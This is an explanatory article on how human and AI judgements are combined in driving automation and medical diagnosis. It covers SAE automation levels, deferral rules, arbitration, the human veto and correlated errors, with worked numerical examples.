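# Shared Decisions Between Humans and AI in Driving and Medical Diagnosis

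## What it means for a person and a machine to decide together

Human-machine consensus is a set procedure for turning a person's judgement and a machine's judgement about the same case into one action. A car either brakes for a shape in the road or drives on. A hospital either calls a woman back after her mammogram (a breast X-ray) or sends her a letter saying that all is well. The person and the computer program may disagree, but only one action can be taken, so somebody has to settle beforehand how their judgements will determine which one.

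People and AI now share decisions on a large scale in both driving and medical diagnosis. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, described fleets of robotaxis (driverless taxis) growing on three continents in December 2026, with a fully driverless service newly open on the Las Vegas Strip. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared at least 255 AI devices for radiology in 2025, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

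In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on industries where a failure can kill people or do serious damage. They found no single term for interaction between people and AI, and several terms with more than one meaning. Wilson, Natali and colleagues, who study clinical software, avoid "partner" and "teammate" in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* because such words attribute human qualities to a program. "Judgement" needs the same care, because a person's judgement is a belief about the case, while a machine's is an output such as a label, a score or a planned path. Calling that output a judgement does not imply that the machine has agency or responsibility.

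### Agreement, approval and merging

"Consensus" can refer to three different arrangements. It can mean agreement, where the person and the program reach the same answer, or approval, where one side proposes and the other accepts or refuses, as when a driver confirms a lane change that the car has suggested. It can also mean combining two separately formed judgements by a rule fixed in advance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study one such rule, in which a person and an AI decide independently, their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, discuss simpler rules, such as acting only if both the person and the AI flag the case, or acting if either does.

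Approval looks the most like human control but is probably the weakest as evidence. A radiologist who agrees with a high suspicion score after seeing it has judged the machine's opinion rather than given an independent one. She might have reached the same conclusion unprompted, but nobody can now find out. Merging keeps the two judgements separate long enough to reveal any difference, which then has to be dealt with. Agreement also becomes a problem when people treat it as the goal. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), a paper on expert panels, points out that defining consensus narrowly as numerical agreement can suppress dissent.

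A person and a machine can agree on an action and still be wrong. In an invented driving case, a driverless car stops behind a van in a narrow street. Its software computes that the gap beside the van is clear and sends a camera picture to a person in a control room, who looks and confirms. Low sun has washed out the part of the picture that contains a cyclist, and the car pulls out. In an invented medical case, a program scores a patient's chest X-ray as normal, and a radiologist who has not seen the score also reads it as normal. They worked separately, but both missed a small tumour because they relied on the same image, in which the heart's shadow hid it. Such errors also happen in practice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a driverless car passed a stopped school bus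 after a remote worker wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals.

Campagner and colleagues describe a shared decision using four variables, each with two possible values: the truth X, the human judgement H, the AI's judgement A and the final decision F. A combination rule determines F from H, A and any other information available in the situation, but not from X. All the simple rules they examine satisfy a condition they call Agreement, which means that when H and A match, F matches them too. These rules therefore cannot produce a correct decision when the human and the AI are both wrong.

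How often a person and a machine agree on a wrong answer depends heavily on whether they err on the same cases. Suppose a person and a program each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 cases and both wrong on 1, so they agree on 82. If they tend to err on the same cases and are both wrong on 6, they agree on 92. The share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from 1.2% to 6.5%, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that the answers are reliable.

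People can't always find out in time whether a shared decision was right. The FDA made this argument in April 2026, Carey reported, when it refused to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale. The agency said that nobody may know whether the reader's conclusion, the software's output and an individual patient's actual disease match until the output has already led to a misdiagnosis.

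### What the person in the car has to do

The standard vocabulary for driving comes from SAE International, an engineers' association. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 on the next street. The levels differ in who performs the "dynamic driving task" (steering, braking, accelerating, and watching for and responding to objects and events on the road) and who takes over when something fails.

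Level 2 automation is driver assistance: the car controls its steering and speed together, but the person is still driving. The driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to take control "with or without warning" (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*).

Strictly, automated driving systems start at Level 3, where hardware and software perform the whole driving task while engaged. J3016 calls the person at this level the fallback-ready user, who must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver gets some time to prepare. The length of that time is vague. Under an earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), the system was expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after its request. Carmakers are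 still bringing Level 3 systems to market. Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei, China, and plans deliveries for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce its eyes-off system on an updated 2028 Cadillac (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

A Level 4 system must not rely on a person for safety. If it fails, or leaves the conditions its makers designed it for, it must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop. Some Level 4 cars will still have a steering wheel, which causes confusion. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, explains that to stay safe, the person must drive if prompted at Level 3, while any such prompt at Level 4 is about reaching the destination.

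All these definitions assign roles rather than describe what people do. SAE International is open about this, and gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control but "still has the role of driver" while neglecting it. Defining roles this way is reasonable for a standard, but it becomes misleading when someone reads "the driver supervises" as a finding about how drivers behave.

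A driverless car may have nobody in the driver's seat to help, so operators employ people elsewhere. SAE defines remote assistance as a remotely located human providing information when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage (quoted in Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021, *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*). The system performs the driving task throughout. If a person steers or brakes from afar, the standard treats that separately, as remote driving. The British standards body, BSI (2023), also excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance.

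The line between assisting the system and driving is unclear when a remote assistant classifies an object, for example by judging whether a school bus has its signals on. SAE's approach allows this, but Bogdoll and colleagues point out that recognising objects is part of the driving task that the system is supposed to perform itself.

### Where AI enters a diagnosis

AI for triage changes the order in which clinicians read images. It picks out images that look urgent and moves them up the queue or alerts a clinician. It supplies no other finding, according to the definition in FDA's *Product Classification*, and the clinician then reads the image as usual. Wilson and colleagues treat triage as the first of two decisions that appear to address the same question, and note that the first often rests on much less information than the second.

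FDA guidance from 2022 describes software that goes further by marking the parts of an image that may reveal something abnormal, such as a nodule on a lung scan. Software that also gives a probability of malignancy belongs to a separate class, for diagnosis. The US regulation *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR) leaves the diagnosis and the management of the patient to the clinical user.

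The machine's marks can appear while the clinician reads or only after a first unaided reading. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists this timing among the factors that may affect clinical performance. The clinician makes an unprompted judgement only when the marks appear after that first reading.

AI can also work as an independent reader. Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers independently judge the same image and a set procedure resolves disagreements, often through arbitration by a further reader or a panel. Software can replace one of the two readers. This is a pure form of merging, and it gives the program's output more weight than a mark on a screen, because a "normal" from the software counts as one of the two readings.

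In the newest role, the machine advises on a whole case. A doctor gives a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) the patient's history, symptoms and test results, and it returns a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. She can then ask it follow-up questions. The value of any adviser depends on how well the person can tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) expresses this as a formula with two rates: how often people who are wrong accept correct advice, and how often people who are right accept wrong advice.

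### Counting hits and false alarms

Comparing these arrangements requires a way to count their errors. The numbers below are invented but roughly similar in size to those in real breast screening. Of 10,000 women screened, 60 have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and called back | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

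Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the procedure flags, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, here 9,443 of 9,940, or 95%. The positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged woman has cancer, here 54 of 551, or a little under 10%. Recall means calling a screened person back for further tests, and the recall rate here is 5.5%. (In machine learning, "recall" is another name for sensitivity, which often causes confusion.) Of the six women whose cancer the screen missed, some will get a diagnosis before their next screening appointment. Doctors call these cases interval cancers.

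Overall accuracy is nearly useless for this purpose. The procedure in the table classifies 95% of the women correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.4% of them correctly.

The predictive value also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same procedure flags 900 of them along with 450 healthy people. Two in three flags are now correct, although sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Driving is at the other extreme, because there is no reason to brake during almost every second on the road. Even a very small rate of false alarms can therefore cause more needless braking than necessary braking.

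### Seconds and days

A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres every second. If the "several seconds" of notice at Level 3 means five seconds, the driver has about 150 metres in which to look up, understand the scene and act. At Level 2, the driver may get no notice. By contrast, a screening mammogram can wait days for a second reader and longer for a third.

Besides allowing more time, a doubtful mammogram differs from a car at speed in having a tolerable state to wait in. The minimal risk condition is an attempt to create such a state for driverless cars. Once the car has stopped, a remote assistant can consider its situation without a real-time deadline, although a car stopped in a live traffic lane is not safe for long. Some medical decisions are urgent too. When a stroke is suspected, waiting itself does harm, and the case for triage software is strongest.

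The acts also differ in that a collision cannot be undone, whereas a recall leads to more images and perhaps a biopsy, the removal of a little tissue for examination. These tests can correct a false alarm in screening, but the patient still has to go through them. A false alarm also takes longer to recognise in screening than in driving. A driver who brakes for a shadow usually finds out within a second or two, while the FDA noted in its April decision that a physician often cannot tell a true flag on a mammogram from a false one without a biopsy. A missed cancer takes even longer to recognise, because no further test follows and it may stay hidden until symptoms appear or the next screening.

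Expectations of the person are much higher in radiology than in driving. A Level 2 driver needs only an ordinary licence and may be on the way home after a long shift. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) argued that the main clinical users of such software should have the training to interpret the images without it. The contrast is less clear in practice, however. The College also complained that some manufacturers describe the intended user too loosely to separate trained physicians from other staff.

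## Deciding which tasks go to the human and which to the machine

A designer can divide the work between person and machine once, before anyone uses the system, or write a rule that divides it case by case. The older literature is almost entirely about the first approach.

### Dividing the work in advance

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. It rated people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. It rated machines better at responding quickly and with great force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever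 machines do better and leave the rest to people.

The Fitts list's entry on patterns, which favors humans, is outdated because programs now perceive patterns when they read mammograms. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and in 1962 Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, still defend it because it captures the main reason people automate tasks, which is that machines perform them better. They also report the most serious criticism, from Dekker and Woods, who argue that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because giving a task to a computer changes what the person does and creates new weaknesses. Driver assistance supports this criticism, since a car that keeps itself in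 lane relieves the driver of steering but adds the job of watching it steer. But de Winter and Dodou fairly reply that theories about teamwork between people and machines rarely help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The scale is unrelated to SAE's levels of driving automation. At the bottom the person does the whole job, and a little higher the computer lists options or suggests one. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it announces its choice and carries it out unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person is told afterwards. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of inattention. If a driver is looking at a phone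 and doesn't respond to a proposed lane change, the car stays in its lane at level 5 but moves over at level 6.

A single level of automation cannot fully describe a system that does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore assign a separate level to each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The table applies the stages to a Level 2 car that suggests lane changes and to a program that marks mammograms for a radiologist.

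| Stage | Car | Mammogram program |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Cameras and radar track lanes and traffic; the driver must watch as well | The program receives the image; the radiologist may also have earlier images and the patient's history |
| Analysing it | Software estimates whether the gap is large enough | Software marks suspicious areas and scores them |
| Choosing an action | Software proposes the change; the driver approves or refuses | The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman |
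| Carrying it out | The car steers | Clinic staff contact her and do the tests |

Software does much of the analysis in both columns of the table, but it carries out the action only in the car. A hospital could change the allocation without changing the software. For example, letting the same program replace one reader in double reading would change its role in choosing the action but not its role in the analysis. Evidence that a program analyses images well is therefore not enough to determine how much of the decision it should have.

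### What automation leaves for people

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft, raised an objection in *Ironies of Automation* that anyone dividing work in advance still has to answer. She observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody designed as a job.

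Much of the work left to the operator is taking over when something goes wrong. This is harder than running the plant normally and requires more skill than average, but manual skill fades without use, and operators get little practice while the automatic system is in control. The operator also needs an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop it, whereas someone who takes over from an automatic system may have only seconds.

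The operator's remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A more basic problem is that the designer installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asked the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. When the two disagree, it is unclear which should prevail. The operator can judge only whether the computer's decision looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

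The 1951 report anticipated some of this. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over from them, and it warned that a pilot who relied on the autopilot might lose skill, as de Winter and Dodou point out. So the list's compilers did not think comparing abilities was enough.

Bainbridge drew her argument from process plants and cockpits, and it applies unevenly to cars and clinics. It fits Level 2 driving closely. It has less force against a Level 4 car that can stop safely by itself, and Bainbridge herself made an exception for systems that are simple and cheap to shut down, which she said should shut down automatically. The argument also has less force when a radiologist reads every image before seeing the program's marks, because she keeps practising the whole task. It applies fully once software clears the easy images and sends the radiologist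 only the hard ones.

### Dividing the work case by case

Sending people the hard cases is the purpose of deferral, in which the machine decides some cases and passes others to a human. The rule for choosing comes from ordinary decision theory. The machine should defer when its own expected loss on a case is greater than the human's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If every error costs C, asking costs q, and the machine and the human would err on this case with probabilities m and h, it should defer when

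C × m > C × h + q.

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100, asking the human carries a penalty of 1, and the human errs 1% of the time. Asking then carries an average penalty of 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2. The machine should defer if its own risk of error is 3%, because deciding alone would carry an average penalty of 3, but it should decide if its risk is 1.5%, because the average penalty would then be only 1.5.

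At an error rate of 1.5%, the machine is still less accurate than the human. Asking the human in 1,000 such cases would prevent five errors, worth 500, but would cost 1,000. Anyone who thinks this shows too little care for those five patients is arguing that an error should have a cost above 100, and the rule can use a higher figure. It can also assign a higher cost to a missed cancer than to a needless recall.

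The rule should account for the human's error rate as well as the machine's. Deferring to a person whenever the machine's confidence is low ignores the possibility that the case is hard for both, as a blurred image may be. If people err on 4% of the cases where the machine's risk is 3%, asking them has an expected loss of 5, so the machine should decide, however doubtful the case.

Case-by-case deferral also means waiting for the human's answer, so it suits medical screening much better than driving, unless the car can slow down or stop first.

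### Learning when to ask

The machine has to estimate the two error probabilities. Methods known as learning to defer do this from past cases that record both the correct answer and the human's answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses two functions, a classifier that gives an answer and a "rejector" that decides whether to use that answer or the human's. The system's loss on a case is the classifier's loss if the machine keeps the case and the human's loss if it defers. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss from deferring as a weight multiplied by the human's error, plus a fixed amount. The example above uses a weight of 100 and a fixed amount of 1.

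Training can't easily minimise the number of errors directly, because a small adjustment to the program usually changes none of its answers, so the error count doesn't show which way to adjust next. Researchers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that its best solution is also best for the original problem. Mozannar and Sontag found the first surrogate with that guarantee for problems with several possible answers. They treated "defer" as one more answer the program could learn to give. The guarantee is limited because it applies to an ideal program, while a real one comes from a restricted family. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports that several early surrogates later failed a stricter test, which requires training to find an error-free combination of classifier and rejector when the family contains one.

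CoDoC, a system from Google's research groups, adds deferral to an existing diagnostic AI. It uses the AI's confidence score as an input and leaves the AI itself unchanged, Analytics India Magazine reported. It learns from past cases which score ranges are those where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and it defers new cases in those ranges to a clinician. In one scenario, it cut false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms without increasing missed cancers, according to Google DeepMind (2023). The same percentage cut would spare about 124 women a recall in the previous section's invented screening round, which had 497 false alarms.

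Google DeepMind described the settings as hypothetical. No clinician worked with the system, which chose between opinions that clinicians had already recorded while reading ordinary caseloads. The result shows that the AI and the clinicians were accurate on different cases and that a rule could use this difference, but not how clinicians would read if only deferred cases reached them.

### What breaks the estimates

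The rule works well only if the program's estimates of its own error risk are accurate. A well-calibrated program is wrong on about 1.5% of the cases to which it assigns a 1.5% risk of error. Suppose that a new scanner changes the images and the true figure rises to 4% while the program still reports 1.5%. The program keeps deciding those cases itself, with an average loss of 4 per case, when asking a radiologist would bring a loss of 2. This overconfidence is hard to notice because no human sees the affected cases. To detect it, a hospital would have to send a random sample of them to a radiologist or wait for interval cancers to appear.

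Human readers also change over time. They tire, gain experience and leave, so a rule fitted to last year's staff may not suit this year's. Deferral itself changes their work, since a reader who used to see mostly healthy images now sees mostly doubtful ones. The human may also have information that the program lacks, and *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) notes that such an expert may outperform even the best possible classifier. This is a good reason to consult the expert, but the extra information also makes the expert's accuracy on a particular case harder to predict from the program's inputs. A rule that always picks the most accurate reader would soon overload that person, so *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on each person's workload.

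Human answers to learn from are also scarce. If the reader's 1% error rate is estimated from 100 of her past decisions, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no errors, in which case she looks infallible and the machine defers to her too often. There is about an 8% chance that it contains three or more, and then the machine keeps cases it has a 3% risk of getting wrong, which it should have passed to her. Estimating her accuracy separately for each kind of case takes far more data. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that earlier methods generally assume this information is already available, and treats the number of questions put to experts during training as part of the problem to be solved.

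### Asking for part of a judgement

All these methods hand over the whole case or none of it. *When Should Humans Step In* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a case a person should assess when an AI has already roughly assessed every part. The researchers used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Language models scored all ten. The researchers then predicted the reviewers' overall score from the AI's assessments plus human assessments of only three aspects. The average error was within 0.013 of the error with human assessments of all ten.

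To choose the three, Tan and colleagues look for aspects on which human judgement varies in ways that the AI's output can't predict, and on which that variation affects the outcome. The rule most people would try, choosing the aspects on which human and AI disagree most, did substantially worse. If an AI rates every patient's pain two points too high, a simple correction recovers the human rating, so there is no need to ask the human. If it gives every patient the same rating, it may be close to the human on average, but its ratings don't show which patients are suffering.

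A language model extracted the human assessments in this test from published reviews, so they are closely tied to the scores they were meant to predict. The error figures are probably optimistic, according to the study. The rule also picked the same three aspects for every paper in these data, so although the method can adapt to each case, it recommended a fixed division of labour. The same might happen in a hospital whose cases are fairly uniform.

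Clinicians have asked for something similar in the diagnosis of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within hours. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used a sepsis alert built into their hospital's record system. The alert calculates a risk score and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. All six had come to ignore it, although hospital policy required staff to answer each alert. One emergency physician said that if her department followed the alert, it would diagnose sepsis three to four hours later than it did on its own, partly because the program needed data that didn't yet exist when a patient arrived.

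The clinicians described their work as forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. The alert addressed only the last step, but the clinicians wanted help earlier, such as a reminder to consider sepsis or advice on which laboratory test to order next. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype, SepsisLab, that forecasts sepsis risk over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the forecast is and ranks the missing tests by how much each would reduce that uncertainty. When the uncertainty passes a set limit, SepsisLab recommends more tests. This resembles deferral, except that the program prompts the clinician for information instead of a verdict.

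The approach worked well on stored hospital records. The researchers measured how often the program ranked a patient with sepsis above one without. The figure was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% of results the program selected.

The evidence that the new role suits clinicians is much weaker. The same six people tried the prototype in sessions of about half an hour and liked it, but nobody measured whether they diagnosed sepsis sooner or more accurately. Their complaints about the old alert also didn't separate its role from its quality, so they might have accepted an early, accurate verdict. They also objected to a program making a decision that belonged to them. That objection matters because an alert that everyone ignores helps no patient, but it doesn't show that verdicts are the wrong kind of help.

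### Who has the last word

In *Reliability or ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova (2025) set out the case for leaving the final decision to a person. People can weigh moral considerations, adapt to situations that the training data didn't cover and, unlike a program, bear responsibility for what they do. Many people also feel safer knowing that a person is in control, and the law often favors this too. But Söffker and Shyshova also ask why a more reliable decision-maker should give way to a less reliable one. They add that a machine's decision always has some human influence, because people chose its criteria, training data and settings. That is true, but those people made their choices without seeing the particular patient or road.

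The argument against a human veto is that it can add more errors than it removes when the machine is already accurate. Suppose a machine errs on 20 of 1,000 cases. A skilled reviewer catches half of those errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29, so the total rises from 20 errors to 39. If the same reviewer checks a worse machine that errs on 200 cases, she catches 100 errors and introduces 24, so the total falls to 124. As the machine improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn.

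An experiment by Söffker and Shyshova seems to show this happening. People identified objects in road scenes under time limits of 5 to 10 seconds. The error rate was about 22% when people worked alone, about 20% when an AI marked the objects first and a person made the final decision, and about 30% when the person judged first and reconsidered after any disagreement with the AI. Söffker and Shyshova put the AI's own error rate at 11.3% and conclude that it did better alone than every arrangement involving people.

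A veto can do harm, as the arithmetic shows, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it. The 11.3% comes from a standard score for how well a detector finds and locates objects in a set of images, not from the share of wrong answers in the trials people took part in. In the AI-first arrangement, people accepted a wrong result 295 times and successfully corrected one 496 times, out of 3,390 trials. If those categories mean what their names suggest, the AI was wrong in at least 23% of the trials, and giving the human the final say slightly reduced the errors.

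A hospital can find out whether a particular veto helps by recording each override and checking later who was right. Even then, accuracy may not be enough to decide whether the veto is worthwhile. A reviewer who introduces ten needless recalls but stops one disastrous error may be well worth having, and her record on familiar cases is a poor guide to her value on unfamiliar ones. Bainbridge expected people to keep a role in risky systems partly because the public wouldn't accept such systems without them.

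But final authority is of little use without time to exercise it, and a driver with one second to notice and correct a steering error mostly lacks that time. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that if engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

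## Turning two judgements into one decision

A hospital or a carmaker can combine the human's and the AI's judgements under a fixed rule instead of giving either one the last word. Many cars already use two such rules. Automatic emergency braking lets either the driver or the software stop the car, whereas a suggested lane change needs both to agree. In medicine, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call these rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". A third option is arbitration.

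### Either, both or an arbiter

Suppose a radiologist flags 75% of cancers and clears 97% of healthy women, while a program flags 80% of cancers and clears 95% of healthy women. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the program is as likely to miss a cancer the radiologist caught as one the radiologist missed.

If the clinic recalls every woman whom either of them flags, it misses a cancer only when both miss it. That happens in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of cancers, so sensitivity is 95%. A healthy woman avoids recall only if both clear her, so specificity is 0.97 × 0.95 = 92.15%. If the clinic recalls only women whom both flag, sensitivity falls to 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. Both wrongly flag 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15% of healthy women, so specificity rises to 99.85%.

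Under arbitration, an arbiter decides the cases on which the radiologist and the program disagree. Both flag 60% of cancers, both miss 5%, and they disagree about the other 35%. An arbiter who flags 80% of the disputed cancers adds 28 percentage points, which brings sensitivity to 88%. The radiologist and the program also disagree about 7.7% of healthy women. If the arbiter clears 90% of those women, specificity is about 99.1%. The table applies each rule to 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer.

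| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiologist alone | 75% | 97% | 45 | 298 |
| Program alone | 80% | 95% | 48 | 497 |
| Either flags | 95% | 92.15% | 57 | 780 |
| Both flag | 60% | 99.85% | 36 | 15 |
| Arbitration | 88% | 99.1% | 53 | 91 |

The "either" and "both" rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Arbitration reduces both kinds compared with the radiologist or the program alone, which makes it an example of complementarity, but it requires another reading of about 786 cases, only 21 of them cancers. It also depends on how well the arbiter judges disputed cases, which are probably harder than average, so her record on ordinary mammograms may overstate how well she would do.

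*Beyond AI advice* compared arbitration with showing people the AI's advice, using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. Arbitration was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who saw correct advice that contradicted them adopted it 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, whereas 80% of advised people kept their own correct answer.

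Arbitration did better because the AI was right in 77% of cases. With a less accurate AI, it could easily do worse. The comparison was also a simulation. The "arbiters" were people who had judged the cases alone, without knowing that they were settling a dispute.

In six datasets, Berger and colleagues found that arbitration between a person and a machine was 2 to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was more accurate than arbitration in all six.

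Berger and colleagues also show how the three rules relate. If the machine flags every case, arbitration means acting when either of two people flags a case. If the machine flags none, arbitration means acting only when both people do. Settings in between give intermediate balances of misses and false alarms.

### When both miss the same cases

A second person who is right only 47% of the time does slightly worse than a coin toss, probably because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too.

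Suppose the program in the example still finds 80% of all cancers but now finds only 50%, instead of 80%, of those that the radiologist misses. The share of cancers that both miss rises from 5% to 12.5%, so the sensitivity of "either" falls from 95% to 87.5%. The sensitivity of arbitration falls from 88% to 83.5%, because a cancer that both miss never reaches the arbiter. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect for pairs of laboratory tests.

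Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express this as a formula for mammography:

probability that both miss = (human miss rate × machine miss rate) + covariance.

The covariance measures how strongly the two tend to miss the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 0.075 in the example above, where 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.125.

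The covariance can be positive even when the two readers work separately, because some cancers are harder for both to see. Suppose half of all cancers are easy to see and half are hard. The radiologist misses 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, and the program misses 4% and 36%, so their averages are still 25% and 20%. If neither influences the other, both miss 0.2% of the easy cancers and 16.2% of the hard ones. Overall, both miss 8.2% of cancers, instead of the 5% expected if the covariance were zero.

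A less accurate program can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a second program raises as many false alarms as the first and finds only 70% of cancers, but misses just one in ten of the cancers that the radiologist misses. Under the "either" rule, she and the second program together find 97.5% of cancers, compared with 87.5% for her and the program that finds 80%. A hospital that compared only the two programs' average sensitivity would buy the wrong one.

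Separate accuracy figures for the radiologist and the program don't show how many cancers both would find. If their sensitivities are 75% and 80%, flagging a case when either one does could find anywhere from 80% to 100% of cancers. Flagging it only when both do could find 55% to 75%. The lower end of that second range is the sum of the two sensitivities minus 100%, a rule given in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*. To narrow these ranges, a hospital needs both judgements on the same set of cases.

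Shared errors do less harm among healthy people, at least under the "either" rule. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that specificity then rises when the two tend to raise the same false alarms. If the radiologist and the program both flag the same harmless shadow, the clinic recalls one woman unnecessarily, whereas it recalls two if they flag harmless shadows in different women.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured how much shared errors limit the benefit of combining people's cancer diagnoses. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority votes among simulated committees were right 70.5% of the time, but would have reached 75.6% if the members' errors had been independent. Shared errors therefore removed about two-thirds of the possible gain. People who had AI help while diagnosing made fewer errors in common, so using AI doesn't always make people's errors more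 alike.

### Weighing judgements by confidence

A yes or no leaves out how sure the judge was. Bayesian combination uses this information by comparing how often a given judgement occurs in people with and without the disease. The radiologist flags 75% of women with cancer and 3% of healthy women, so her flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 25. When she clears a woman, the odds fall to about a quarter. In the screening example, where the odds start at 60 to 9,940, a woman whom the program flags and the radiologist clears has a 2.4% chance of cancer.

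Now suppose the program gives strong and weak flags. Strong flags go to 40% of women with cancer and 0.5% of healthy women, and weak flags go to another 40% of women with cancer and 4.5% of healthy women. If the radiologist clears a woman, her chance of cancer is 11% after a strong flag and 1.4% after a weak one. "Either", "both" and arbitration all treat these two women alike.

Multiplying the odds in this way is correct only if the errors are independent. Otherwise, it can count the same evidence twice. Well-calibrated confidence scores aren't enough to avoid this problem. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will do worse than the least accurate judge in some situations, unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge.

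An invented group of 125 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Of whom ill | Human's estimate of risk | Machine's estimate of risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 20% | 90% |
| 15 | 5 | 20% | 20% |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated, and each alone makes 15 errors. Following the more confident judge produces 25 errors, because that judge is wrong every time the two disagree. Averaging their estimates also produces 25. But anyone with a record of past cases would notice that the patients the judges disagree about are always healthy, and could use this to cut the errors to 5.

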